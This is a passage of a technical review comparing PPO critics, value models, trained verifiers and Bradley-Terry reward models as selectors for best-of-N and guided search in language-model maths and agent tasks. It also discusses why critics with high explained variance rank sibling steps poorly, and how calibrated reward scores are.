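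The differences were much smaller for a chatbot built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Its responses earned an average reward of 1.72 with plain sampling, 1.70 with search guided by the reward model and 1.75 with search guided by the critic. In human ratings, critic-guided search had a win rate 5 points higher than plain sampling. The large gains on sentiment may therefore depend on that task's simple goal and its limit of 20 tokens per continuation.

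### Critics and trained verifiers on finished solutions

A PPO critic was more useful on finished text in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with PPO and used the critic to choose among the model's own MATH-500 solutions. Averaging the critic's token values over each solution worked better than using only the last token's value.

In theory the last value should be the best guide, but the average may have worked better because it smooths out errors in individual values. The average also gives little weight to the critic's value for the finished text, which PPO doesn't train directly. The final score worked best for PQM, whose training does include the last step of a solution.

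Even with averaging, the critic chose less well than a verifier trained by RL^V, the method that the paper proposes. RL^V is meant for reinforcement learning algorithms that have no critic. These algorithms already produce large numbers of solutions labelled right or wrong, and RL^V uses them a second time. After each solution it adds a question asking whether the solution is correct, and trains the policy to answer "Yes" or "No". The training objective is

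J = J_RL + λ × J_verify

J_RL is the usual reinforcement learning objective, and J_verify is the average log-probability of the right verdict over equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The constant λ sets the weight of verification. When the model later chooses among its solutions, it scores each one by the probability of "Yes".

Unlike likelihood, this policy score comes from training on labelled solutions, as an outcome verifier's score does. Razin and colleagues likewise found that a model scoring responses by its probability of "Yes" behaved like a scalar reward model.

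Verification training made the scores better at choosing solutions. *Putting the Value Back in RL* compared models trained with RL^V against models that had the same reinforcement learning but no verification training. Both kinds answered the same yes-or-no question about their solutions, and the scores weighted a majority vote. With 512 solutions per problem, RL^V was 4% more accurate on MATH-500 and more than 10% more accurate on graduate-level physics questions. On MATH-500, it needed up to 32 times fewer solutions to reach the same accuracy. Without the training, best-of-N using the probability of "Yes" scored well below a majority vote on AIME 2024.

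Part of the improvement came from better candidates, because the jointly trained policy often solved more problems in a single attempt. A further test removed this advantage by having the trained verifier choose among solutions from the original Qwen model. In that test, the weighted vote was 5% more accurate than a plain majority vote, even though the solutions differed somewhat in style from those of the improved policy, on which the verifier had trained.

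The verifier can also share a network with the policy but have its own output layer. *Putting the Value Back in RL* tested two such heads, one trained to classify solutions as right or wrong and the other to predict a score by regression. On a balanced set of correct and incorrect solutions, both were less accurate than the yes-or-no verifier. The policies that shared a network with these heads also solved fewer problems, which suggests that training the heads interfered with the rest of the network. The result therefore doesn't show that a scalar head on a separate network would choose worse. The yes-or-no verifier was about as accurate as a separate verifier trained on solutions from the same reinforcement learning run.

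Joint training can still harm the policy. With GRPO, raising λ improved the verifier's accuracy from about 50% (chance) to about 80%, but the policy's single-attempt accuracy fell from about 54% to 35%, so the verifier would have worse candidates to choose from. The trade-off was milder with leave-one-out PPO, which compares each solution's reward with the average of the others. With that method, the policy solved the most problems at an intermediate λ of about 1, where the verifier was also strong. The paper also tried RL^V with VinePPO, which estimates values from fresh rollouts instead of a critic.

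### A value model and a reward model from the same solutions

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closer to a controlled comparison. They trained a value model and a Bradley-Terry reward model, each with 1.5 billion parameters, from the same starting network on the same solutions. They then used each model to choose among solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes long chains of reasoning.

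To build the collection, Wang and colleagues had four DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters write solutions to about 45,000 maths problems. They cut each solution at four random points and had the smallest model complete it from each one. They labelled each completion correct, incorrect or, if it ran past the length limit, incomplete. The value model learned to predict this label at every token of the completion, using a cross-entropy loss. Its value is the predicted probability of "correct", which estimates how often the smallest model would succeed from that point.

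The method resembles OVM, which also copies outcomes to earlier positions. The main difference is that other models wrote many of the openings, so the value model was trained on a wider range of partial solutions. The method also doesn't require dividing the reasoning into steps, which is difficult for long chains because line breaks often fall in the middle of a thought.

The Bradley-Terry model learned from pairs of finished solutions to the same problem, one correct and one not.

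Wang and colleagues tested both models in a weighted majority vote over finished solutions and in a block-wise beam search. With a budget of N, the search kept N/2 partial solutions. The policy wrote two alternative continuations of each, up to 4,096 tokens long, which gave N blocks. The selector scored every partial solution with its new block, and the program kept the N/2 with the highest scores. The policy could write at most 16,384 tokens, so a solution had at most four blocks. The N/2 finished solutions then entered a majority vote weighted by the same selector's scores.

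Suppose N = 4, so the search keeps two partial solutions. The continuations of the first have values of 0.81 and 0.60, and those of the second have values of 0.52 and 0.47. The search keeps both continuations of the first solution and drops the second solution. If this happens early, all the final solutions share the same opening and may share the same mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore ran several smaller searches independently for larger budgets and combined their solutions in one vote.

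They also converted each Bradley-Terry score r to σ(r) before using it to weight a solution in the vote, and they found this conversion crucial.

The table shows accuracy with a budget of 256 on four competitions of 30 problems each. The comparison also includes two process reward models with 7 billion parameters each. The Math-Shepherd model estimates each step's chance of leading to a correct answer, while the Qwen model judges whether the step is correct.

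| Method and selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 71.0% | 38.9% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 39.7% |
| Weighted vote, value model | 69.6% | 45.1% | 29.1% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Weighted vote, Bradley-Terry | 72.0% | 40.5% | 25.3% | 24.6% | 40.6% |
| Weighted vote, Math-Shepherd | 71.2% | 40.0% | 27.9% | 25.6% | 41.2% |
| Weighted vote, Qwen | 70.6% | 39.1% | 25.4% | 24.0% | 39.8% |
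| Search, value model | 72.0% | 46.7% | 31.4% | 32.8% | 45.7% |
| Search, Bradley-Terry | 73.1% | 40.6% | 28.1% | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Search, Math-Shepherd | 70.6% | 41.9% | 30.0% | 23.9% | 41.6% |
| Search, Qwen | 71.1% | 38.9% | 26.7% | 24.2% | 40.2% |

The value model had the highest average with both methods. Unlike Liu and colleagues' critic, it was better at choosing among finished responses as well as unfinished ones. This may be because its training included the end of each completion, where the label is already determined.

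The value model led the Bradley-Terry model by 2.6 points in the weighted vote and 3.4 points in the search, or about three and four problems out of 120. The weighted-vote averages have standard deviations of about 1.5 points, so that lead is uncertain. The search averages varied less, by 1.0 and 0.5 points, but over only three runs. On AIME 2024, the Bradley-Terry model was slightly ahead with both methods. Wang and colleagues had used that competition to choose the training settings for both models, so the other three competitions are a cleaner test. The value model led on those by 3.3 to 6.1 points.

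The value model also received much more training than the Bradley-Terry model. It made five passes over 2.5 million completions, while the Bradley-Terry model made one pass over about 122,000 pairs, which contain at most a tenth as many solutions. The Bradley-Terry model's loss levelled off quickly at every learning rate that Wang and colleagues tried, so more passes might not have helped, but more pairs could have. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using a collection of solutions, and doesn't establish that a value is a better score than a reward when both models learn from equally many examples.

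Searching improved results by 2.5 points with the value model and by 1.7 with the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry model had trained only on finished solutions, but it had evidently learned something that also applied to partial ones. Blocks of 4,096 tokens may make this easier, since a block that long often contains much of the solution.

To test whether the value model's choices during the search caused the improvement, Wang and colleagues ran the same search but kept blocks at random, using the value model only for the final vote. Accuracy was lower than with value-guided choices at every budget. When half of the searches chose at random and half used the value model, accuracy was roughly in between.

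Searching no longer gave the same benefit over choosing among independent solutions when the program ended by returning the single highest-valued solution instead of taking a vote. Of the block lengths tested on AIME 2024, from 16 to 16,384 tokens, 4,096 worked best. Shorter blocks lowered accuracy, perhaps because more frequent choices give an imperfect value model more opportunities to discard a good solution.

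Some of the value model's advantage over a plain vote may come from avoiding solutions that never finish. On some benchmarks, up to half of the policy's ordinary attempts reached the length limit. The value model counts an unfinished solution as a failure, and searching with it reduced the average length from 12,793 to 11,219 tokens.

In other cases, the value model gave a lower score to a block with a mistake in its reasoning. One HMMT problem asks for a four-digit number whose square root stays the same when its first digit is moved outside the root sign. The answer is 3375, because √3375 = 3√375. One block was based on a misreading of the problem and put the first digit at the end of the number as well as outside the root. The value model gave this block 0.337 and a block with the correct interpretation 0.999. A score of 0.337 is still high for a solution built on the wrong equation, although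 the policy could in principle have corrected the error later.

The process reward models were larger than the value model but barely improved on a plain vote, and searching added only 0.4 points for each. Wang and colleagues suggest that long chains of reasoning were too different from the text these models were trained on. If so, we learn more from the comparison about matching the selector's training data to the policy than about whether it is better to score steps or tokens.

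The value model had a similar problem with stronger policies. It had learned to predict how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model would succeed, rather than how often they would. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and a budget of 128, search guided by the value model averaged 56.4%, compared with 50.5% for a plain vote. With a 14-billion-parameter policy and a budget of 64, the lead was smaller, at 61.0% against 59.6%, and on AIME 2025 the search did worse than the vote, at 59.6% against 67.0%.

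No selector came close to the limit of 63.9%, the share of problems for which at least one of 256 attempts was correct. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 19.4% in a single attempt. The value-weighted vote achieved a little over half of the possible improvement, and a plain vote achieved most of that gain.

### A reward model trained with a "Q-function"

Value and reward can also meet inside one network. Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, kept the Bradley-Terry loss and the scalar head but added a second loss on the hidden states. They call the result a Q-function reward model, although its Q-value is not an expected reward in the sense used so far. It is the cosine similarity between the hidden state hₜ at a token and a goal state g:

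Q = (hₜ · g) / (|hₜ| × |g|)

The goal state is the average of the final hidden states of all the preferred responses in the training data. A Q-value near 1 therefore means that the network's hidden state for the text so far resembles that of a typical good ending, and a value near −1 means the opposite. According to earlier theory for this kind of training, this similarity is approximately proportional to a Q-function whose reward is for reaching the goal.

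The extra loss compares pairs of positions. The positive pair consists of an earlier and a later position in the preferred response, and the negative pair consists of a position in the preferred response and one in the rejected response. If their cosine similarities are c⁺ and c⁻, the loss to minimise is

L = −ln σ(c⁺) − ln [1 − σ(c⁻)]

The loss is 1.39 when the similarities c⁺ and c⁻ are both zero, and drops to 0.85 when c⁺ rises to 0.8 and c⁻ falls to −0.5. Training therefore moves the hidden states of a good solution towards that solution's later states and away from the later states of a bad one, without labels for individual steps. The full training loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus half of this loss.

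Nath and colleagues trained a standard reward model and a Q-function reward model from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same pairs of maths solutions. They used each to choose among 50 solutions per problem, generated by that same 7-billion-parameter model. The methods in the first five rows of the table use either no score or the ordinary reward score. Only the method in the last row uses the Q-values directly, by discarding every solution in which any token has a Q-value below zero.

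| How the answer was chosen from 50 solutions | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 84.8% | 55.6% |
| Highest reward, standard model | 80.8% | 43.8% |
| Highest reward, Q-function model | 84.6% | 51.7% |
| Vote among the five highest rewards, standard model | 84.3% | 54.0% |
| Vote among the five highest rewards, Q-function model | 86.2% | 59.7% |
| Vote after removing solutions with a negative Q-value | 86.0% | 59.6% |

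The extra loss raised the accuracy of the top-ranked solution by 3.8 points on GSM8K and 7.9 points on MATH. The two reward models shared their data and starting point, so the extra loss is a likely cause of the gain. But the improved model's top-ranked solution was still no more accurate than a plain vote on GSM8K and was 3.9 points less accurate on MATH. The model beat the plain vote only when the program used it to remove weak solutions and then voted among the rest.

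Filtering by Q-value and voting among the five highest rewards gave almost identical results. This is unsurprising, because the reward and the Q-value are computed from the same hidden state. On partial solutions, their correlation was at least 0.98 when the reward head was a single linear layer. The experiment shows that a value-like training loss can improve a reward model, but it provides little evidence about whether a Q-value is a better selector than a reward.

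Nath and colleagues measured how often a correct MATH solution received a higher reward than an incorrect one, across problems. The rate was 61.8% for the standard model and 70.8% for the Q-function model. The Q-function model's rate fell to 62.6% when the goal states for the extra loss came from arbitrary responses instead of from the preferred and rejected solutions to the same problem. The benefit thus seems to come from contrasting good and bad attempts at one problem, which a selector also has to do.

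### One value model for steps and final answers

A value model can choose both the next step and the final answer, as in Wang and colleagues' search. *KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) applies this idea to agents that answer questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. Each step is a piece of text the agent writes, such as a search query, a summary of its earlier work or the final answer.

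The value model has 4 billion parameters and learns from the agent's own attempts, each labelled right or wrong. At every token the agent wrote, the value model predicts the probability that the final answer will be right. Its input includes the retrieved documents, but the training loss leaves them out because the agent didn't write them.

At each step, the agent writes two candidates, and the program continues with the higher-valued one. The program runs N of these attempts in parallel, scores the finished attempts with the same value model, and either returns the highest-scoring attempt's answer or takes a weighted vote. For an agent trained on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that each require finding one entity matching several clues, accuracy rose from 59.6% with a single attempt to 70.4% with 17 guided attempts.

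The increase comes from both better steps and choosing among 17 answers, and the two figures don't show how much each contributed. A related agent, trained on two tasks, improved by a similar amount without a value model. It made 20 independent attempts, read their final answers and wrote its own answer, which raised its accuracy on the same questions from 58.5% to 69.5%. The comparison is rough because the agents had different training. The guided agent also wrote two candidates for every step, so its 17 attempts required about as much generation as 34 ordinary ones.

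Writing a new answer can also improve on the best candidate, which no selector can do. On questions about a company's internal notes, where a good answer collects many separate facts, *KARL*'s agent combined five attempts into one answer, which was better than all five 23.7% of the time.

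## Why can an accurate value function fail to rank alternatives?

To choose the next step of a solution, a value function has to compare siblings, which share all their text except the latest step. The usual measure of a critic's quality barely tests this ability. Explained variance compares the critic's squared errors with those of a constant guess:

explained variance = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

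Here v is the true value of a partial response, v̂ is the critic's prediction and v̄ is the average true value. A perfect critic scores 1, and a critic that always predicts v̄ scores 0.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) trained policies and critics with PPO on two sets of maths problems. The critics' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally indicate a well-trained critic. They then tested how well the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model ranked steps. The policy wrote five possible next steps from the same starting point, then completed each one 256 times to estimate how often it led to a correct answer. For most of training, the critic gave the best step the highest value about as often as random guessing would (20% of the time), and it improved only slightly later.

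VinePPO, which replaces the critic with an average over nine completions, consistently found the best step with high accuracy, so the alternatives evidently did differ. Some of these choices may still have been close to ties, because most steps barely change the chance of success and an average over 256 completions has a standard error of up to 3 percentage points.

The critic's errors also grew later in the response, while the errors of the averages over nine completions shrank. Fewer outcomes remain possible later in a response, so a few completions are enough to estimate the value there.

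### Differences between states and within them

A critic can explain most of the variance in value and still rank alternatives poorly. Suppose five partial solutions have true values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each has two equally likely next steps, one worth 0.05 more than the partial solution and the other 0.05 less, and the critic gives both steps the value of the partial solution they continue. The variance between the partial solutions is 0.08 and the variance within each pair of steps is 0.0025, so the critic explains 0.08/0.0825, or 97%, of the total. But because it gives both steps in a pair the same value, it can't do better than chance at choosing between them.

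A different critic could output 0.55 for every better step and 0.45 for every worse one. It would always choose correctly but explain only 3% of the variance.

Random errors would harm the ranking less. If each prediction had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the critic would explain 88% of the variance and still order about 76% of the pairs correctly. A critic that explains much of the variance but ranks pairs no better than chance has probably learned how promising each partial solution is, and almost nothing about how continuations of the same partial solution differ.

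The training loss encourages this because, in the example, a critic can remove 97% of the avoidable squared error without distinguishing any siblings. This may also have contributed to an earlier result, in which a PPO critic did no better than random at choosing among 50 finished continuations.

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) argues that as a critic's explained variance rises, each prediction gets closer to the truth, so the difference between two predictions becomes more reliable. The example shows that this can fail when the true differences are small. Explained variance is better suited to judging a critic as a baseline, which PPO subtracts from the reward to make its updates less noisy. *EVPO* (2026) found that the sign of the explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic used this way helps or hurts training.

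*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in robot policies. A value head distinguished states that led to success from states that led to failure with up to 90% pairwise accuracy, but its ranking of candidate actions was almost unrelated to their outcomes. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a training objective dominated by differences between states, and suggest training advantage heads on sibling branches.

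### Flat values along a response

Critics also miss changes in true value within a single response. These matter because the change across a step is that step's advantage.

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated true values at nine points in each response, using 128 completions per point. They checked whether the critic's value moved in the same direction as the true value between neighbouring points. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PPO, the directions agreed 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one solution, the model correctly derived sin² x = 0 for one case, then wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992 across this claim, while the critic's value rose by 0.036.

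Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this problem value flattening. As training progressed, their PPO critic became better at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones, but its values varied less within each response. They trace part of the problem to the loss. With the settings they used, every position in a response has the same target, the final reward R. If v_t is the prediction at position t and m is the average prediction for the response, the loss splits into two parts:

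average of (v_t − R)² = (m − R)² + average of (v_t − m)²

The second part penalises any variation in the critic's values within a response. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 and the critic's values are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The loss is 0.16 + 0.05 = 0.21. A constant prediction of 0.6 would reduce it to 0.16, even if the rising values were correct.

Even with this penalty, the true values would give the lowest squared error if data were unlimited, but most long prefixes appear only once in training. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring positions, which share nearly all their text, produce similar gradients. Training on every position therefore repeats almost the same update many times and can pull neighbouring values together.

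Their remedy applies the critic's loss at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response, with a fourth at 95% for long responses. At the three main positions, this reduced the error in the critic's values relative to each response's average by 36%, 11% and 21%. Compared with ordinary PPO, it raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks from 37.6% to 45.6% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Using fewer positions was not enough by itself, since the smaller policy averaged only 36.6% with three random positions.

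The critic in *TPPO* instead predicts changes in value. If the reward is 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives

ln [V(sₜ₊₁) / (1 − V(sₜ₊₁))] − ln [V(sₜ) / (1 − V(sₜ))] = ln [P(aₜ | sₜ, success) / P(aₜ | sₜ, failure)]

For example, if a text has a value of 0.5 and the next token is twice as common in successful completions as in failed ones, the odds of success rise from 1:1 to 2:1 and the value becomes 0.67. The critic outputs one number per position, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum into a probability. It learns from final outcomes with a cross-entropy loss, so it needs no labels for the individual changes.

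With the policy held fixed, this critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. On changes that were easier to distinguish from sampling noise, it was correct 53.9% of the time, compared with 51.1%. Policy accuracy improved much more. With the new critic, average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The new critic's values were also closer to the true values at every position tested, which may explain more of the improvement than its slightly better predictions of direction. An improvement in the policy is therefore weak evidence that the critic can rank steps.

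### Why critic values miss the step with the error

If a critic's value fell at the first mistake in a solution, the program could discard the faulty step. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such drops in the values of a PPO critic for a 4-billion-parameter model. The critic's value at the last token was a good guide to whether the whole response was correct. On hard competition problems, correct responses received higher values than incorrect ones in 88% of comparisons. Many of these comparisons were between responses to different problems, so the figure partly measures how well the critic recognises hard problems.

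Within a solution, the value fell when the model identified a contradiction, started guessing or used up its token budget without much progress. It didn't fall at the earlier error that caused the contradiction. It rose when the model verified a conclusion, but not at the steps that had led to it.

Wu and colleagues attribute the late drops in value to what a value estimates, which is the chance of final success rather than whether the current step is correct. If a model is likely to correct an error, the true value should barely fall. But this doesn't fully explain the late drops. A text's true value is the average value of its possible continuations, so if an error usually leads to a contradiction that lowers the value, an accurate critic would lower the value at the error itself. The late drops were observed in preliminary experiments and a few displayed samples, which don't show how often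 they occur.

### Has the critic memorised early text?

Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that critics do better on early text because it resembles their training data, so they can rely on memorisation. Later steps are more varied and require the critic to generalise. A critic that had memorised how often the policy solved each training problem could have high explained variance without being able to distinguish between siblings.

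The experiments support this hypothesis only indirectly. Raising the sampling temperature makes responses more varied, and this helped VinePPO learn faster. PPO didn't benefit, and its training diverged at the highest temperature tested.

A critic's error can grow over the course of a response even without memorisation. Suppose a policy solves a problem 40% of the time, and the critic outputs 0.4 throughout every solution. The critic is exactly right at the start, but by the end, when the true value is either 0 or 1, its average error is 0.48. The error of the *TPPO* critic also grew towards the end of responses on AIME test problems, even though memorised training problems should have helped it little at the start.

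### Is one forward pass too little computation?

A standard critic reads a partial solution and estimates its value in a single forward pass. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that one pass may not be enough computation. They cite a proof that calculating some value functions is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Fixed-depth transformers can solve only a class of problems that theorists believe is smaller. Writing out enough intermediate steps removes this limit. The proof concerns specially constructed tasks, so it doesn't establish that judging an ordinary maths solution is equally hard.

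To test the idea, Shan and colleagues trained scalar critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed 8-billion-parameter policy. The larger critics were no more accurate than the smaller ones, and results at every size varied widely between training runs. Generative critics, which reason in text before giving a score from 0 to 10, had lower errors at every size and improved as they grew.

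They then tested whether the critics could pick the best of several candidate segments, using repeated completions to estimate the true values:

| Candidates | Random choice | Scalar critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

This is the most direct evidence that a remedy improves ranking among alternatives. Even the generative critic missed the best of eight candidates two-thirds of the time. The scalar critic did better than random choice, unlike the one in *VinePPO*, perhaps because Shan and colleagues pretrained theirs on a fixed policy before reinforcement learning.

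The generative critic's prompt also stated the policy's size and recent success rate. Removing these hints raised the mean squared error only slightly, from 0.051 to 0.058. Training mattered much more, since GPT-5, given the same hints but no training for the task, had an error of 0.129. A strong model may be able to assess a solution well without being able to predict how often a particular weaker model would finish it correctly.

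The generative critic had an even larger advantage on problems unlike those in training. Its error was 20% lower than the scalar critic's on familiar problems, but 52% lower on AIME 2024 and 48% lower on GPQA, a set of science questions. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% accuracy on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.4% with a scalar critic, but each iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation.

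### Does the critic need the policy's own computation?

A separate critic must learn which earlier parts of a solution matter, even though the policy's attention mechanism has already selected some of them. Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026) call this a mismatch between credit and architecture in *Let Credit Follow Computation*. Their aligned critic reuses the policy's hidden states and attention weights, and adds less than 0.5% to the number of parameters.

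They also changed how PPO passes rewards back to earlier tokens. Instead of a constant discount, their method uses a number called a gate, which is higher when the policy's attention is concentrated on a few tokens. They tested both changes separately with a 4-billion-parameter policy:

| Discount | Critic | Explained variance | Rank correlation with targets | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
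| Constant | Standard | −0.15 | 0.11 | 52.6% |
| Gate | Standard | −0.08 | 0.16 | 55.2% |
| Constant | Aligned | 0.45 | 0.52 | 56.4% |
| Gate | Aligned | 0.52 | 0.57 | 61.4% |

The aligned critic predicted values better and improved the policy, especially when combined with the gate. But the standard critic had negative explained variance, so its predictions were worse than a constant guess. The PPO critic in *VinePPO* failed differently. It predicted values well overall but couldn't rank siblings.

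The critics also learned a target that is far from the probability of eventual success. The constant discount was 0.61 per token, equal to the average gate. Combined with λ = 0.95, it reduces the final reward's direct weight to about 0.4% ten tokens before the end. A critic's rank correlation with this target is therefore weak evidence of how well it would choose the next step. Shi and colleagues did not test how well the critics rank siblings.

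### Learning the differences directly

One remedy is to train the value function on several next steps sampled from the same prefix. A developer could complete the response from each step many times and use the success rate as that step's label. Responses sampled during ordinary PPO training rarely provide such data.

The loss could then compare differences. For siblings a and b with true values vₐ and v_b, it could be

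L = [(v̂ₐ − v̂_b) − (vₐ − v_b)]²

Any error that affects both predictions equally cancels out. In the example with five partial solutions, the critic that explained 97% of the variance would have a loss of 0.01 on every pair, no better than a critic that gave every text the same value. It could reduce this loss only by learning how siblings differ.

The choice of pairs probably matters as much as the loss. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) trains a critic with a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of states from different trajectories at the same time step, so the states don't usually share a prefix. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) added a ranking loss on pairs of prefixes from the same reasoning trace, using values estimated from repeated completions, but this made no measurable difference. PQM's ranking loss on steps in the same solution did improve the choice of finished solutions.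 Neither of these two experiments trained on different continuations of the same prefix.

Reinforcement-learning researchers worked on this problem before language models. One method, advantage learning, widens the gaps between the values of good and bad actions so that small errors are less likely to reverse their order. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) gives a form that subtracts α(V − Q) from each action's target. At convergence, setting α = 0.5 doubles the gap between the best action and any other. This may help against random errors, but not when the critic has learned no difference between two steps, because there is then no gap to widen.

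Another option is to learn advantages without first learning values. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) shows that immediate rewards and the next state's advantages are not enough to learn them. If the later actions have no effect on a distant reward, their advantages are zero and carry no information about it. *VA-learning as a more efficient alternative to Q-learning* (2023) describes earlier work that avoids this problem by learning advantages from the returns of complete trajectories.

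VinePPO averages over new completions instead of using a critic. With otherwise identical PPO settings, it reached higher test accuracy than PPO on both maths datasets and with both models tested. It matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 to 9 times fewer training steps, although each step took longer. Accuracy improved as the number of completions rose from one to three to nine.

One problem gave f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and asked for g(4). The policy set x to 4 instead of finding the x for which f(x) = 4, and VinePPO gave this mistaken step an advantage of −0.6. In another solution, two routine steps received advantages of −0.3 and +0.4, even though neither contained a meaningful mistake or insight. Swings of this size can be sampling noise when there are only nine completions per prefix.

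Small differences take many more completions to detect. If two siblings have true success rates of 45% and 55%, nine completions each would rank them correctly only about two-thirds of the time, with ties split evenly. With 256 completions each, the ranking would be correct about 99% of the time.

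## Do the scores work as probabilities?

Choosing the best of several responses requires only that better responses get higher scores. Other uses, such as deciding whether a response is good enough to return or how many more to generate, depend on how high the scores are. They need calibrated scores, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the responses scoring 0.7 succeed.

Expected calibration error measures how far scores are from actual success rates. An evaluator sorts responses into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of responses. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and its outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower values are better on both measures.

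Suppose a selector gives five responses a score of 0.9 and four of them are correct. It gives another five a score of 0.3 and one is correct. The gap is 0.1 in both bins, so the calibration error is 0.10. The Brier score is

(4 × 0.1² + 0.9² + 0.7² + 4 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.17

Changing the scores to 0.8 and 0.2 would reduce the calibration error to zero but the Brier score only to 0.16, because the scores still wouldn't separate the exception in each bin from the other responses. A selector that gave all ten responses 0.5 would also have a calibration error of zero, since half of them are correct, but its Brier score would be 0.25. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports calibration error but doesn't use it to decide which score is better. Both measures are averages, so they can also be low when there are large errors among the few highest-scoring responses,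 which are the ones best-of-N returns.

### The zero point of Bradley-Terry scores

If two responses to a prompt have Bradley-Terry scores of 3.2 and 1.7, the probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring one is σ(1.5) = 0.82. Scores of 103.2 and 101.7 also give 0.82, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores.

The zero point can even differ from prompt to prompt, as a short proof in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows. Let c(x) be any function of the prompt, and add it to every reward. The difference between two responses to the same prompt becomes

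[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

Adding 100 to a reward model's score for every response to a maths problem, and subtracting 5 from its score for every response to a request for a poem, would not change its training loss. The scores therefore compare responses to the same prompt, but not responses to different prompts.

The network uses the same weights for every prompt, which probably keeps the offsets from being completely arbitrary, but the loss doesn't make them equal. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) found that the median reward varied widely across 100 prompts scored by the same reward model. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a policy answers some prompts better than others, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether a higher median comes from better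 responses or a higher offset.

Applying σ to a single score r gives a number between 0 and 1 but doesn't solve this problem. σ(r) is the probability that an annotator prefers the response to one that scores zero on the same prompt, and training doesn't determine how good a zero-scoring response is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore calls for a separate calibration step when a program needs a probability, for example to decide which model should handle a question.

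Comparing responses to different prompts would remove most of the ambiguity. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both responses in a pair to answer the same prompt. If they answer prompts x₁ and x₂, the difference between their scores includes c(x₁) − c(x₂), which no longer cancels. With enough comparisons to link all the prompts, only one constant shared by every prompt would remain arbitrary. But these comparisons would be difficult for annotators, who might have to judge whether a poem is better as a poem than a proof is as a proof.

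### Calibrated preferences

A Bradley-Terry model can still be calibrated as a predictor of preferences. If it is calibrated as *RewardUQ* (2026) defines the term, annotators prefer the first response in 82% of the pairs for which the model gives that response a 0.82 probability of being preferred.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a looser version of this. They converted the gap between two responses' scores to a confidence, σ(a × gap + b), a method called Platt scaling. They fitted a and b on half of the pairs in a benchmark and measured calibration on the other half. The calibration error was 2.8% for the *WildReward* model and 8.8% for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. This shows that accuracy rose with the gap in a regular way, but not that the raw preference probabilities were right, because the fit can correct gaps that are too large or too small overall. Keeping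 only the pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half of them, raised the *WildReward* model's accuracy to 87%.

The *WildReward* model also has a fixed zero point, because it learned from labels on single responses. Peng and colleagues collected about 186,000 responses from real conversations and used a language model to infer users' satisfaction from their messages, on a scale from 1 to 4. WildReward estimates the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, which equals the expected label. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 2.8.

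Peng and colleagues tested whether scores were comparable across prompts. Using 948 responses to different prompts, they measured how often a response that satisfied its user scored higher than one that didn't. Their model did much better than the Bradley-Terry models. The test favoured their model because the labels came from the same source as its training data, but it also measured the ability to compare responses across prompts, which Bradley-Terry training leaves out.

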